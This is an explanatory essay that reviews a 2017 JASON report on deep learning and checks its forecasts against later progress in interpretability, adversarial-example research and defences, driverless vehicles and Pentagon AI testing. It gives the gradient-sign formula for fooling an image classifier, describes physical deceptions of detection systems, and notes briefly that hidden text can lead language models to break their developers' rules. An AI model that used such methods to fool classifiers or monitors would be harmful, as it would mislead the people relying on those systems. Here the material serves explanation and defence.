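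JASON had predicted a modest effect, but a single model that can do 41% of such varied work is a large step toward general ability. It still does not meet JASON's definition of AGI, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because it fails on more than half of these projects. Further evidence of progress came in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had worked on since 1859.

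JASON did better on hybrid systems. It expected neural networks to become components alongside search, memory and fixed rules, and current models use search engines, run programs and consult databases. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with versions for Lean, conventional software that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules.

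The division of labor differs from the one in JASON's examples, however. In AlphaGo, a search program used neural networks to judge positions, whereas in most systems now the network controls when other software runs. JASON also expected the "dogma" of deep learning, the belief in training on enormous data sets with few built-in assumptions, to lose ground, but language models succeeded by taking that approach much further.

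JASON named five older approaches that it did not expect to leap forward:

- capturing the judgment of experts, other than to label data;
- modeling the physical world with fixed equations, for example in computer vision;
- computing directly with complex symbols;
- building rule-based systems that never make errors;
- imitating the way that living minds work.

None of the approaches on JASON's list displaced deep learning, so the list was broadly right. Two have become more valuable in combination with neural networks. Experts' judgments now help train language models, and proof checkers such as Lean apply strict symbolic rules. JASON had allowed for both, since it made an exception for labeling and noted that using symbolic methods to verify software and hardware was an active field.

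JASON even foresaw how its forecast about AGI might fail. One of the report's figures showed a street scene with an accordion player, and JASON asked whether another person in the photo would put money in the player's tip bag. No machine in 2017 could discuss that question, but JASON thought deep learning might make this possible with a data set that covered a wide enough range of human activity. Text and photos from the web turned out to be such a data set. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it showed the model explaining what was odd about a photo of a man ironing clothes on a moving taxi, and current models can discuss tipping a musician just as easily. One photo isn't enough to tell whether the person will pay, but JASON had asked only for a plausible discussion.

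## Unreliability, adversarial examples and military use

JASON had a second reason for caution, and more data would not remove it. The group doubted that anyone could establish how a deep network would behave outside the conditions its developers had tried. Its argument, spread over several pages, runs roughly like this:

1. Training sets a network's behavior through millions of weights, whose values depend on the data, the order of the examples and the training method.
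2. Nobody can tell from those weights how the network reaches its answers.
3. The network's response to all possible inputs is therefore unknowable.
4. Some of those inputs will always fool it.
5. Mistakes have worse consequences in war than in most businesses, so errors that a company can live with are likely to be intolerable in a military system.

The first step is clearly true. JASON added that two networks trained differently for the same job would probably disagree about unusual inputs, which developers are least likely to test. The other steps need more checking.

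### Reading the weights

JASON thought the mass of learned numbers made it "impossible to really understand" how a network works. Interpretability researchers have tried to understand what goes on inside networks, but two leading teams recently lowered their aims. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team had hoped to understand networks fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. The team now favors work that should improve safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

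*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of the newer tools, which translates a language model's internal numbers into English. It is built from two copies of the model. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry information about the numbers, but nothing in training directly requires it to be true. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind for monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

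Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, is much more hopeful. It returns to GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner. Researchers had once found almost no units in its last layer that they could easily interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of that layer's units easy to interpret. If this holds up for other networks, JASON's second step is too pessimistic. But knowing what each unit responds to is not enough to predict how thousands of units will combine on an unfamiliar photo, and a military buyer needs to know that.

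The third step also depends on the number of possible inputs. A color photo of 1,000 by 1,000 points contains 3 million numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible photos has more than seven million digits. Nobody could test any program on all of them. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove facts about the code instead. *Reluplex*, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, did this for neural networks in February 2017, a month after JASON's study appeared. It proved safety properties of networks for steering drones away from collisions, but each network had only 300 units. Image-recognition networks are far larger, and "unknowable" is still close to the truth for them.

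### The panda and the gibbon

JASON's evidence for the fourth step was an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photo that GoogLeNet labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They altered it with this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

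Here x is the list of numbers that make up the photo, y is the correct label, θ is the set of network weights, and J is the error. For each number in the photo, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the error would grow if that number rose a little. The attacker can calculate it by back-propagation, as in training, but changes the photo instead of the weights. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step.

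With ε = 0.007, a value of 0.500 becomes 0.507 if raising it increases the error, and 0.493 if lowering it does. This is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, so a person sees the same panda. GoogLeNet labeled the new photo "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The formula uses only the label "panda" and changes the photo to raise the model's error for that label. The model happened to label the result "gibbon", though JASON described the change as the most direct route from panda to gibbon. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can get it with a similar formula that lowers the error for that answer.

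JASON also explained adversarial examples differently from the paper it cited, writing that a space with millions of dimensions will always contain misclassified "pockets". Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trace this idea to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others, who suggested that rare pockets might lie close to almost every ordinary photo. In the cited paper, Goodfellow and his co-authors, including Szegedy, argued that no such pockets were necessary. They attributed adversarial examples to networks' nearly linear behavior, which lets many tiny changes add up.

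If a unit has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the unit's weighted sum increases that sum by ε × m × n. With 3 million inputs, an average weight size of 0.001 and an ε of 0.007, the increase is 0.007 × 0.001 × 3,000,000 = 21, easily enough to change an answer. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the sum by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

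Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast with handwritten digits. They used larger changes (ε = 0.25), and a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training it on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%, while training it on digits with random noise left the rate at 86.2%.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the unit's ordinary total also grows with the number of inputs, so the change need not become larger in proportion. They enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about 51 times as many inputs, and found the problem no worse. They also built a simple set of images on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. They argued that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two categories tilts so that it runs close to the data. The enlargement test is weaker than it looks, since stretching an image adds inputs but little information.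 The result on the simple images is harder to dismiss, and it shows that linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that photos contain patterns that help predict the right label, but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. To test this, they altered a photo of, say, a dog until a network called it a cat, and then labeled it "cat". They trained a new network only on photos like this, whose labels mostly looked wrong to a person. It still classified 63.3% of normal test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the small changes must have carried real information about the labels.

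This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets that arise by accident in one network, and it helps explain why an example made for one network often fools another. An enemy may therefore not need a copy of the network it wants to deceive. The linear account can still be partly right, since it describes how small changes add up, while fragile patterns explain which changes matter. JASON's fourth step holds under either account.

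### Defenses and their cost

The most common defense is *adversarial training*, which adds altered photos to the training set under their correct labels. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that use such defenses, runs a standard set of attacks on each one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, an ordinary network scores 94.78% without an attack and 0.0% under attack. A well-known defense from 2018 raised the second figure to 44.04%. The best results in the ranking in 2026 were these:

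| Photos | Largest change to each number | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three networks date from 2023 or 2024, so the ranking shows no progress since then. The CIFAR-10 network needed 300 million extra computer-generated images for training. The ImageNet score, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), may be a little high. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same type of defense dropped from 75.28% to 73.10% under a stronger attack.

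Defended networks also classify ordinary photos less accurately. According to Bunzel, the best undefended network gets 91.0% of ImageNet photos right with a single guess, 12.2 percentage points more than the most robust network. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but the 30 defended ImageNet networks still scored an average of 8.5 points lower than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. A military that bought a defended network would get protection against a rare attack but more mistakes in ordinary use.

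Networks with mathematically proven robustness are even less accurate. One small network on RobustBench correctly classifies only 44.73% of the test photos when they are unaltered, and a proof shows that no change within the limit can make it wrong on 32.24% of the test photos. Language models have similar weaknesses, since carefully written or hidden text can lead them to break their developers' rules.

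### Engineering with unreliable parts

JASON grouped these problems under the "ilities", its word for engineering qualities such as reliability. It compared deep learning with software as Mary Shaw described it in a 1990 paper. In Shaw's account, an engineering field begins as a craft practiced by talented amateurs. It becomes a commercial practice when skilled people make products using procedures they know work, often without knowing why. It becomes professional engineering once a science supports it and trained people can calculate in advance what a design will do. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, had gone through all three stages. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and urged the Pentagon to help it toward the third.

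JASON thought ordinary software engineering could handle the code that runs a network. It considered the weights the hard part and made three main proposals for dealing with them.

One approach was to put the network inside a larger system, where conventional software could check and override its output. This works when a fixed rule can catch the mistake. For example, a program can stop a truck from exceeding a speed limit, whatever the network's output. But checking whether the object in a photo is a tank or a tractor requires recognizing it, which was the reason for using a network.

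JASON also wanted the Pentagon to state acceptable error rates in its requirements and to test systems outside the conditions they were built for. Ordinary tests can mislead even when the network works as intended. Suppose a network finds 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In a test with 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it raises 96 alarms, and 95 are right. On a road with 100 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, the same network raises 194 alarms, and 99 are false. JASON added that some errors are far worse than others, and that commercial developers had found it very hard to anticipate the worst ones.

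The third proposal was to plan for retraining, since most networks need it when targets or surroundings change. JASON counted easy retraining as an advantage over older target-recognition software, which engineers had to recode by hand. It said the military would have to buy systems it could update often. However, retraining changes the weights, and by the reasoning in JASON's first step, the new network may behave differently from the old one on unusual inputs. Each update therefore needs new testing, and frequent updates leave less time for it.

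### Self-driving cars and army trucks

JASON's main example of unreliability outside the laboratory was driving, and its report contradicted itself on the subject. The summary stated that self-driving vehicles "are now limited less by technology than by policy." But the chapter on military use reported that self-driving cars were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and predicted "at least a decade of challenging work" for military ground vehicles. Cars had to cope with things that were only slightly unusual, such as snow, old lane markings, careless children and garbage cans in the wind.

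The chapter was closer to the truth. Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving tests in 2015, yet Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020. Rules mattered more in California, but technical failures also shaped those rules. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had already hit, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the next year.

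Driverless taxis now operate on a large scale. Waymo reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. It also reported that, over 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The cars still have trouble in unusual situations. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do.

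For the military, JASON suggested something easier, a convoy with a driver only in the first truck. It warned that highway driving would be simpler than dealing with a traffic light that changed when only part of the convoy had passed, or reversing the whole line. The Army began trying such convoys with soldiers in 2019 and later hired companies to fit supply trucks with more independent driving systems. In 2026 it was still testing these systems, and people still drove its ordinary supply convoys. The Marine Corps has gone further with a missile launcher that has no cab, which a Marine can steer remotely or set to follow another vehicle. JASON's forecast of "at least a decade" looks about right for trucks ten years later.

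### Image recognition in the field

The Pentagon began using image recognition before these problems were solved. Project Maven's software for drone video reached units in the Middle East by the end of 2017. JASON's advice about retraining proved correct within a year. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of Maven, told Defense One in December that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, and that the team had to refine the software in the first days there.

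Retraining did not solve the problem. Manson (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. The military still used Maven, with people checking the results. Its software helped narrow down targets for more than 85 US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, 2024.

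An experimental Air Force program that had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle did worse when testers gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that it was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own confidence was about 90%. No enemy had interfered with the images. A confidence score like that is dangerous because it gives an operator no reason to check the result.

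Deliberate deception can be crude. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot that had spent days learning to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Adversarial training against tiny changes in brightness would not have helped, because a cardboard box changes the picture far more than such training covers.

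Russia has laid car tires on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision programs to recognize the aircraft, but she gave no error rate. Visual deception can fool people too. According to the Washington Post, Russian drone crews mistook Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers for real ones, and the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles by August 2022. A human check therefore reduces the risk from a network's mistakes but doesn't eliminate it, especially when the person sees only the same picture as the network.

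### Testing since 2017

A 2012 Pentagon directive required realistic testing of autonomous weapons and new tests after changes to their software, and a January 2023 revision kept these requirements. The rules did not provide a working method for testing AI in general. A National Academies study in 2023 found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that use AI. The Pentagon's AI office has since published testing guides and software tools, and in December 2024 the department issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

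The Defense Department's priorities then shifted toward speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons to 46 people, about half its previous size. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 described moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and created a board that can waive internal rules, including some on testing. It also called for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test them outside normal conditions, as JASON had recommended.
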